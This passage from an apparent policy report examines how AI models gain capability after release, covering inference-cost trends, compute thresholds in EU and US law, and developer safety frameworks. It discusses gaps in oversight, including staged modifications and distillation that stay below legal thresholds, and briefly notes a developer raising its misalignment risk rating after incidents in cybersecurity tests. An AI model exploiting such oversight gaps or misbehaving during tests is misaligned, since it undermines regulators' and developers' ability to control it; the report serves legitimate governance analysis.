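| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
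| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on separate cyber tasks, but only those from almost seven months earlier on the simulated network attack. The open models still matched the same closed ones on separate tasks when AISI used its full set of 96 and allowed 50 million tokens for each. AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

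Other evidence suggests a larger gap between the best open and closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models. CAISI and AISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that closed-model companies sometimes hold back their best models. The newsletter Interconnects objects that such comparisons use simple scaffolds and fixed token budgets instead of the software in which developers trained the models.

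All these figures compare successive new open models with successive new closed ones, so the lag would be the same even if no open model improved after its release. Defenders can use the lag to estimate how soon an ability now available only behind a company's safeguards will be available without them, and so how long they have to prepare. It isn't a measure of how much a particular set of weights will improve after release.

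The scores used to measure the lag include one example of such a gain. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1 on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2024, and the May 2025 version of R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, scored 142.2. Five months of further training added 9 points, slightly more than the difference between open and closed models in 2026. DeepSeek did this work itself, but V3's weights were public, so a well-equipped outsider could have done it too.

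A model released with reasoning training already included, unlike V3, probably has less to gain from further training, and its users have less reason to try it. On the same index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 in August 2025. By April 2026, users with the necessary hardware could get almost 11 points more by downloading another open model, Kimi K2.6, without training anything.

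## What a long run costs, and how fast that cost falls

A released model can also become riskier without further training or a better scaffold if it becomes cheaper to run. If a result takes a $10,000 run at release, few people will pay for it, but many could if the same run later costs $100. A tester with enough money could have seen the result on the day of release. How soon many people can afford such a run depends on how quickly the cost of running models falls, which researchers dispute.

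### Ord's argument that the burden lasts

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that better results from reasoning models will keep getting more expensive to use. His argument has four steps:

1. Scores rise with the logarithm of inference compute, so each equal step up takes ten times as much compute as the level before it.
2. Users pay this cost on every run. An extra $100 million of training adds only 10 cents to each of a billion runs, but a run that uses $100 of inference costs $100 however many customers there are.
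3. More reinforcement learning is a poor substitute. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford increases that large only because they started from very little, and soon they won't be able to.
4. Most further gains from this kind of training will therefore need much longer reasoning, which raises the cost of use by orders of magnitude.

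The figure of 10,000 comes mainly from OpenAI's charts for o1. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, a hundredfold increase in inference raised o1's score on AIME from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the score half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, then matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Without rounding to a half, these scores give about 4,300. Both figures are rough because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis.

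In the online version of his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1 per cent to the training cost of the first reasoning models. But most of their headline results needed about 30 times as much inference. In a report for GovAI, he also considers what a shift towards inference means for legal limits on training compute.

Ord (2025) doubts that falling prices will solve the problem. After he criticised the cost of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, people told him that the cost would soon fall. In April 2025, he pointed out that ARC Prize had instead raised its estimate for the cheaper o3 setting from $20 to $200 per task. But this corrected an earlier estimate, so it is weak evidence about how prices change over time.

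### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI accepts much of this. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more inference, adding inference often takes less compute than doing more reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching a model to use longer outputs well, and that users pay for those outputs on every run.

The dispute is about the third and fourth steps. Epoch AI considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin because a better algorithm can make its returns much steeper. In one set of experiments at much smaller scale than o1, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

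In its example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord looks at the cost of the best models at release, while Epoch AI tracks the cost of achieving the same result over time. Each older level of performance can get cheaper while the best available performance gets more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, although Anthropic had cut one of its token charges by 75 per cent.

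Part of the rise may also come from AI systems taking on bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute for the same job. A run that costs $1,000 is cheap if it replaces $20,000 of human work. Another Redwood Research analysis measured the longest tasks that models could complete at least half the time for no more than a set fraction of human pay. Progress was just as fast with limits ranging from a quarter to a thirty-second of the human cost. This weakens the claim that recent progress depends on unaffordable runs, but it doesn't show that any particular run gets cheaper after release.

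### Why the price estimates differ

Published estimates of the fall in price range from almost nothing to several hundredfold a year. They measure different things, and the most important difference is between the price of a token and the cost of a finished task. *Token Arena* (2026) gives a formula that connects them:

- cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens per answer ÷ share of answers that are correct

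Suppose a model's tokens cost $10 per million, and it writes 10,000 tokens per answer and is right half the time. Each correct answer costs 20 cents on average. If another model is equally accurate and its tokens cost $1 per million, but it writes 200,000 tokens per answer, each correct answer costs 40 cents on average, twice as much despite the lower price per token.

The largest estimates measure only the price of tokens. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, with a median of 50. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a factor of about 19 a year. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI called its own token-price estimate less than ideal evidence,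 because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably skewed by developers training for the benchmarks.

Studies that include the number of tokens find a smaller fall in cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from the MIT FutureTech research group, multiplied the tokens used on benchmarks by the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025. It found that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

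A later Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracks the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games since 2023. For each score, they followed the cheapest model that could reach it at each point in time. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives the report's estimate that this cost fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of getting about 81 per cent of questions right fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

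The cost also falls faster when a level of performance is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* gives the report's average declines as 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a level and 32 per cent a quarter two years later, equivalent to falls of about 75 times and 5 times over a full year. One possible reason, which Emberson and Roodman didn't test, is that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. A forecast based on the first few months would then overestimate how fast the cost falls in the following years.

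*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) looks at the whole market instead of the cheapest models and finds a much slower decline. It combines 21,024 list prices with ability estimates based on benchmark scores to calculate how the price of a given level of ability changed. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price, measured per token, fell by about 40 per cent a year (a factor of 1.7), with no fall in the last six months. Removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data reduced the estimated decline by half or more under two of three statistical methods, although it hardly changed the ranking of models.

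Zhu's data don't establish any decline in the price per completed task. All the intervals include zero, so the price could have risen or fallen. This doesn't refute Emberson and Roodman's estimate, because Zhu's token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 that was applied to earlier months, and because the data include only 14 of the 87 models on their list of cheapest options.

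| Source | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token price of a given performance level | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost per question, cheapest model at a given score | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a given benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Token price at constant ability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |
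| Zhu | Price per task at constant ability | To mid-2026 | No clear fall |
| Zhu | Token price of the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 times |

The best-supported estimate is that the cost of a fixed result falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year for someone willing to switch to whichever model provides it most cheaply. The cost probably falls more slowly for most customers, who don't keep switching, and for work that differs from benchmark questions. Epoch AI notes that small models distilled from larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

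### The same weights or a newer model

Only the last row of the table shows how the price of a released model changes. Zhu found that the list price of a given model fell by about 7 per cent a year, and that all of the larger, quality-adjusted decline came from more capable models entering the market. Half of that decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini appeared. If the weights and the setting stay fixed, a task takes about the same number of tokens, so its cost should fall no faster than the price of a token.

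The difference affects how long a safety test remains valid. If a newer model achieves the old one's result more cheaply, more people can get that result, but the newer model can have its own tests and safeguards. If the old model itself becomes cheaper to run, more people can afford its longest runs under the safeguards it already has. If its weights are open, it may have no effective safeguards.

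The same distinction applies to the causes of falling costs that Epoch AI lists. Distillation and teaching models to reason more briefly both produce new weights. The FrontierMath example also involved new weights, since GPT-5.2 was a different model from o4-mini. Better software and chips can instead make existing weights cheaper to run. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which takes less time than generating them one by one. Other methods compress the stored data about the text so far, or move it to cheaper memory.

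A company that sells access to a closed model can keep these savings instead of lowering its price. List prices therefore don't show what a run costs the company, and they leave out private discounts. Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips benefits directly from better software, and also from better chips if the rent rises less than the performance. Their cost of running fixed weights may therefore fall much faster than 7 per cent a year, but none of these studies measures that rate separately.

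### How long a $10,000 run stays expensive

If a run costs C at release and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, it costs C/fᵗ after t years. It comes within a budget of B after log(C/B) ÷ log(f) years. For a run that costs $10,000 at release, this gives:

| Fall per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 | Never |
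| 1.07 times | $9,300 | $8,700 | Over 40 years |
| 5 times | $2,000 | $400 | 22 months |
| 10 times | $1,000 | $100 | 16 months |
| 13 times | $770 | $59 | 14 months |

Using 13 times instead of 5 changes the delay by only eight months. Whether the buyer has to keep using the same model matters far more. A buyer tied to a closed model at its list price may see almost no change in what they pay. A buyer who needs only the result can expect to pay a few hundred dollars or less after two years, most likely by using a newer model.

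Falling prices also matter little where long runs are already cheap, as in the UK cyber tests, where the average run cost about $10. They matter more for projects such as the 19-day MirrorCode run, which cost $2,600. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI writes that evaluators face a problem because spending more on a model reveals more ability, and the price of that ability then falls quickly. A test that stops at an ordinary customer's budget can therefore miss results that the customer will soon be able to afford.

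### Capacity for long runs

A low price is of limited use if there aren't enough chips for everyone willing to pay it. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates capacity by combining chip sales with an index of how well each type of chip runs AI agents. Total capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of computing power, grew only 2.6 times.

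*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model has 262,000 tokens of stored context and receives about 1,000 new tokens per request. With that much context, the result depends on the size and speed of the chip's memory and the connections between chips, as well as on how fast it does arithmetic. Epoch AI applied the index to all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and to all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Its 90 per cent range for the growth between those dates is 4.2 to 5.1 times.

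Most of the difference from the 2.6 comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provided 73 per cent of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak arithmetic. By Epoch AI's model, one GB300, a Blackwell chip, can do as much agent work as eight of the older H200s. If a GB300 cost twice as much to rent as an H200, the same run on the same weights would cost a quarter as much. That probably overstates the saving, because the index leaves out differences in software. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output.

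Growth should also slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation to bring about a 2.2-fold improvement per chip over the GB300, compared with an eightfold improvement in the previous generation.

More capacity doesn't guarantee lower prices, because demand is growing too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) concluded in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of inference. In September, Tom's Hardware put the growth in token use at more than 25-fold in a year. More efficient software and smaller models can narrow the gap by producing more tokens on the same chips. If they don't narrow it enough, companies may raise prices or ration long runs, and it will take longer for most people to be able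 to afford them. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their list prices, PYMNTS reports.

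## Training-compute thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

Several laws on advanced AI cover models based on the compute used to train them. Running a model for longer can make it more capable without adding to its training compute. Further training does add to it, but often only slightly, and the laws differ on whose training counts.

### Why the rules use training compute

A developer has to plan its training compute in advance, so it can tell before training starts whether a rule will apply. Training compute is also fairly easy to estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either the 6ND approximation or a hardware-based count, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100, 10,000 chips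 reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

Training compute is also a rough indicator of a model's ability. In his report for GovAI, Ord explains that models used to improve fairly predictably with training compute. Regulators could therefore set a threshold that covered only a handful of systems and left most of the industry alone.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how loose this relation can be. Training it took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold, according to the estimate Ruiloba Portilla used. Yet after extra training by OpenAI, it did about as well as the closed model o3 on a set of biology tests.

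### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under the Commission's main test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

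Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. This includes post-training and generating training data that the provider keeps private, even the data it throws away. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and generating publicly available data.

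They can also leave out the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation. A developer could train a small model on the answers of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and stay far below 10²⁵ FLOP, because it would count only the compute for training the small model and for generating any answers that are not public.

Training after release counts too, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's life. The provider therefore has to keep monitoring the model's total training compute. This reading is open to some dispute, since the Act's own explanation of the count refers to work done "prior to deployment". The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

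The compute that customers use to run the model does not count toward the European threshold, so training compute determines which developers have to assess systemic risk. Those developers must consider inference compute in their assessments. Ord notes that the code of practice for the most advanced models requires this.

### When someone else modifies the model

The European Commission considers an outsider who modifies a general-purpose model to be its provider only if the change is significant. Its working test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the outsider can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. Anyone who exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

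The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". Even a modification that greatly improves a model may not make the modifier a provider. The reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics took at most 2.4 per cent of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek's V3. An outsider who did the same to V3 would have used about a fourteenth of the compute needed to become the provider.

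The Commission chose a relative limit to treat large and small models alike, since training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. But the amount of training is a poor measure of how much a model changes. The test also applies to each modification separately, so several groups could improve a model in stages, as METR warned in its review of gpt-oss, without any of them becoming the provider. The Commission accepts that few modifications now reach the limit and says it may revise its approach.

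### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a threshold ten times as high. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The total counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

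Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when they release it, and again when they release a "substantially modified" version. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary, by default every three months, of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

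The law leaves it to each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. Whether a better scaffold or a much larger token budget requires a new report may therefore depend on the developer's own criteria.

Outsiders who modify a frontier model are probably not covered. A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, a firm that adds a little training to someone else's model does not meet that definition, but the wording is not entirely clear, because a model's compute total includes the original training run.

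New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally dealt with distillation, which California's law doesn't mention. An earlier bill, as published by the New York State Senate, counted any model made by distilling a frontier model as a frontier model. CounselStack's copy of the 2025 law defines distillation as supervised training that uses a larger model, or its output, to give a smaller model similar abilities.

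That version never took effect. The governor signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers reportedly agreed to changes, and JD Supra reports that the two sides used California's law as their framework. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, she signed the amendment that repealed and replaced the earlier text on 27 March 2026. The current version, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), has the same compute test as California's law and no clause on distillation. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours.

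| What counts | EU, as the Commission reads the Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Later training by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Training by an outsider | Outsider becomes the provider above a third of the original compute | Probably only if the outsider's own compute passes 10²⁶ |
| Generating private training data | Yes, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
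| Training the teacher in distillation | No | Not mentioned |
| Customers' inference compute | No | No |

### One modified model under each law

Suppose a firm takes a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, post-trains it with another 10²⁴ and runs it with 100 times the usual inference compute per task.

In the EU, the firm's duties depend on who made the original model. If the firm did, it already has the systemic-risk duties, because the original training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The new training raises the total to 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This doesn't require a new notification, but the firm must keep its documentation up to date and include the change in its continuous risk assessment.

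If someone else made the model, the firm has added only 2 per cent to the original compute. It would become the provider if it added about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ if it could not estimate the original figure. It is below both limits, so it has none of the duties of a model provider, though it may have other duties if it builds the model into a product. The original provider is still responsible for the original model, but if the weights are open, that provider may never learn what the firm has done.

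In California and New York, the firm has no duties for this model, regardless of who made it, because its total training compute is about half the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take another 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations of training.

The hundredfold increase in inference compute does not affect whether any of these laws cover the model, though it could make the model much more capable. Based on Villalobos and Atkinson's work, Ord estimates that ten times as much inference compute is worth between 3 and 10 times as much pre-training compute. If the gains continued over the whole hundredfold increase, it would be worth between 9 and 100 times as much pre-training compute. The firm's model could then perform like one trained with roughly 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations, well above the American threshold.

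### MIRI's proposed international agreement

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants much lower limits. It has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until people can develop it safely. As Ruiloba Portilla describes the proposal, it contains three thresholds:

- Above 10²² operations, a developer would have to declare a training run, get approval and accept oversight.
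- Above 10²³ operations, post-training would be illegal.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, any training run would be illegal.

The firm in the example would break two of these limits, since its post-training is ten times the post-training limit and the original run is fifty times the training limit. A developer with approval could still train GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations, but not DeepSeek's V3.

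A separate limit on post-training makes sense because a ban on new training runs doesn't remove the strong base models that already exist. But a limit of 10²³ operations still allows a large improvement. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took at most 8 × 10²² operations, so someone with a copy of V3 could repeat it without reaching the limit. The run might still need approval, since it could exceed 10²² operations.

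### Ord's argument about inference after release

Ord gives two reasons why greater use of inference could undermine training thresholds. One is that customers can make a finished model more capable by using more inference compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ would not cover the model.

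He expects this to happen first on a small number of important tasks, where someone might increase inference compute 100,000-fold because they need only a few answers. A person seeking help with a weapon would probably follow the same pattern. Wider use could follow as companies build more data centres.

Ord acknowledges that current methods often stop helping after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, but says companies are working to push this limit back. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much inference compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds, since models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from more inference compute, and the most capable models will probably still be among them.

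Ruiloba Portilla bases his reply on his findings that benchmark scores plateaued and that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. If each level of training compute has its own ceiling, inference can't raise a 10²⁴ model to the level of a 10²⁷ one. He claims only that his results "slightly undermine" Ord's example, and recommends that thresholds allow for some gain from inference.

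Later evidence weakens this reply. In Ruiloba Portilla's own data, newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores peaked. The main exception was a test of reasoning over long documents. His benchmarks also consist of questions with short final answers. On AISI's longer tasks, performance kept improving up to much larger token budgets, especially for newer models in cybersecurity.

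Ruiloba Portilla and AISI both report results on Humanity's Last Exam, but he found a plateau where AISI found further gains beyond the usual token limit. One reason may be that AISI counted a question as solved if any of many submissions was right, whereas his data exclude repeated attempts. His plateaus are therefore weak evidence that more inference compute stops helping someone who can check many answers.

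So the ceiling depends on how the developer post-trained the model, on the scaffold and on whether the task has a good checker, as well as on training compute. This doesn't make Ord's example likely, because nobody has shown a model closing a thousandfold gap in training compute on a broad range of tasks. The models that gain most from long runs are also the newest ones from leading companies, and many of these models probably exceed the European threshold anyway. The laws are more likely to miss models just below a threshold, especially open-weight models that other people can improve.

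### Ord's argument about long runs inside the lab

Ord also argues that a developer could keep using inference compute to improve a model's weights before release, by repeating the cycle of long runs and distillation.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go through much the same cycle of search and training as the Hex agents. After 40 days and 29 million games, it reached an Elo rating of about 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network was still rated 3,055, which is professional level.

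It is uncertain whether language models can improve in the same way. A game of Go has a clear winner, but many useful tasks have no reliable way to check the result. Ord adds that progress could stop after a few rounds, or each round could need a larger model. As of October 2025, he had seen no company use the full cycle successfully on a language model. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models is evidence that a single round works, but not that many rounds would keep producing gains.

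Ruiloba Portilla considers this argument harder to dismiss than the one about use after release, although his evidence is indirect. Models shrink by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of training compute, which makes each answer cheaper to generate. He also estimates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks falls 73-fold a year. That figure depends heavily on how the data are averaged. Another method gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one outlying group. All three figures are well above other researchers' estimates of 5- to 13-fold for the cost of a fixed result.

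Falling prices matter less for a compute threshold than falling numbers of operations. Cheaper chips let a company generate more training data for the same money, but every operation still counts toward the threshold. Smaller models and shorter answers reduce the number of operations.

The compute involved can be very small compared with the thresholds. Generating the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for distillation takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. If the developer made 100 attempts for every example it kept, the total would be 3 × 10²², or 0.3 per cent of the European threshold. Ten such rounds would add 3 per cent. The leading companies do this on a much larger scale. According to Ord, xAI used roughly 10²⁶ operations on post-training for Grok 4, enough to reach the American threshold without counting pre-training.

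Ord's main concern is secrecy. He expects long runs inside a lab to count towards the EU threshold, but says oversight begins only when a company puts the model on the EU market. Until then, the company could have a far stronger model than the public knows about.

The laws close part of this gap. EU providers may have to notify the Commission before training ends if they can foresee that the model will pass the threshold. The Commission also treats internal use as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. It is unclear whether generating training data for the next model would qualify. California addresses the problem more directly by requiring regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential and only large developers have to send them.

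### Proposed repairs

Ord suggests keeping the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for pre-training and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. This would cover models such as gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. It would also complicate the rules, as Ord admits. Since companies now routinely include reasoning training, the lower threshold could end up applying to almost all developers, including many whose models pose little risk.

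The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

**Counting inference used in training.** The Commission's guidelines already count inference used to generate private training data, and American states could copy the rule. It would stop companies from staying below a threshold by moving work from the training run into data generation. Data generation is harder to verify than a large training run, which usually needs many chips in one place. A company can spread data generation over ordinary data centres, where it looks much like serving customers. The rule would also do little about small models trained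 with strong teachers unless it counted some of the teacher's training compute, which the Commission has chosen to leave out.

If the threshold counted customers' inference compute, it would lose its main advantage, because nobody knows before release how much compute a customer will use on a task.

**Capability tests.** Regulators could instead cover any model that can do certain dangerous things when given a large inference budget. This is closest to the risk itself, and would work however the developer produced the ability. Ord says EU law allows such a change but California's law does not. The European Commission can already designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models.

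But that standard moves as the best models improve. An old model could gain a dangerous ability through better scaffolding or longer runs and still be far behind the newest models, so it might never meet the standard. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would avoid this. Any test of abilities also needs a finished or partly trained model, so developers could not know in advance whether the law would apply to them. And a low token limit or a weak scaffold could let a dangerous model pass.

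**Rules for the whole developer.** A law could also cover everything a company does with its models, and apply based on the company's size or spending on AI. Regulators would then not have to decide when one model ends and the next begins, or whether a training run passed a threshold. Ord thinks the secrecy of work inside labs strengthens the case for this approach. He wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. California's law partly takes this approach because its strictest duties depend on revenue, but they apply only if the company has also trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

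Such rules fit the lab argument well, since only a few companies can run that kind of programme at the frontier. They do much less about a small group that downloads an open-weight model, trains it further with little compute and then uses a lot of inference compute on a few tasks. A capability test could in principle cover that group's model, but only if a regulator knew the model existed.

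## Developers' safety frameworks: margins, re-testing and limits on use

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the abilities each company would consider dangerous and explain how it tests for them and which safeguards it uses. A developer can allow for gains after release by keeping a margin between the test result and the dangerous level, testing again later, or limiting what customers can do with the model. Anthropic's framework once set numbers for margins and re-testing but no longer does, and limits on use now provide much of the protection against later gains.

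### Anthropic's fixed triggers and why they went

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic was to repeat its tests every three months or whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation, and keep a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms, so tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency raises effective compute ninefold.

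The buffer was larger than the interval between tests so that a model's successor would still be below the threshold when its own test was due. If a model is a factor of six below the threshold, a successor with four times the effective compute is still a factor of 1.5 below it. But this calculation covers only gains from training. By the trade-off Jones measured in Hex, about nine times as much inference compute would use up a sixfold buffer, and AISI has compared token budgets that differ by a factor of twenty. The typical enhancement in the survey by Davidson and colleagues improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times the training compute would, so a single good method could also have used up the buffer.

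Anthropic found the rules hard to keep in the first year, according to its October 2024 account, which is reproduced on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the best. The tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic had no method that could predict it with confidence. The company judged that each of these lapses posed at most a minimal risk to safety.

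In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic extended the interval to six months of accumulated post-training improvements, because the three-month schedule had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also replaced the 1 per cent figure and the sixfold buffer with requirements to match the effort of likely attackers and estimate informally how much capability further research might add. It explained that "specific methodologies may become outdated when new research developments are introduced". The 1 per cent figure, for example, would have covered most of the fine-tuning known in 2023, but the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero may have taken up to 2.4 per cent of the compute used to pre-train V3.

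The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a looser margin, under which a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company had run into a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. If a developer can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, it also can't measure how far the model is from that threshold.

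### What the frameworks now require

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

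None of these extra triggers applies when an old model improves through a better scaffold or becomes cheaper to run. The next regular report would be the first to cover such a gain. That report must include evidence about each model's abilities, but the policy doesn't require new tests. It also doesn't specify how much elicitation is needed beyond "significant effort", or set a numerical margin.

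Developers can still use the reports to revise their risk assessments of models already in use. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It raised the rating from "very low" in its August 2026 Risk Report, after incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain how its models behave.

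Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI tests a model at its strongest settings, with the best scaffolds available and in a version that rarely refuses, to approximate what a capable attacker could achieve. It treats the result as a lower bound. The framework sets no fixed schedule for re-testing, but calls for a new assessment when an update turns out unexpectedly capable or when OpenAI significantly changes how it offers the model, such as by opening it to fine-tuning or publishing the weights.

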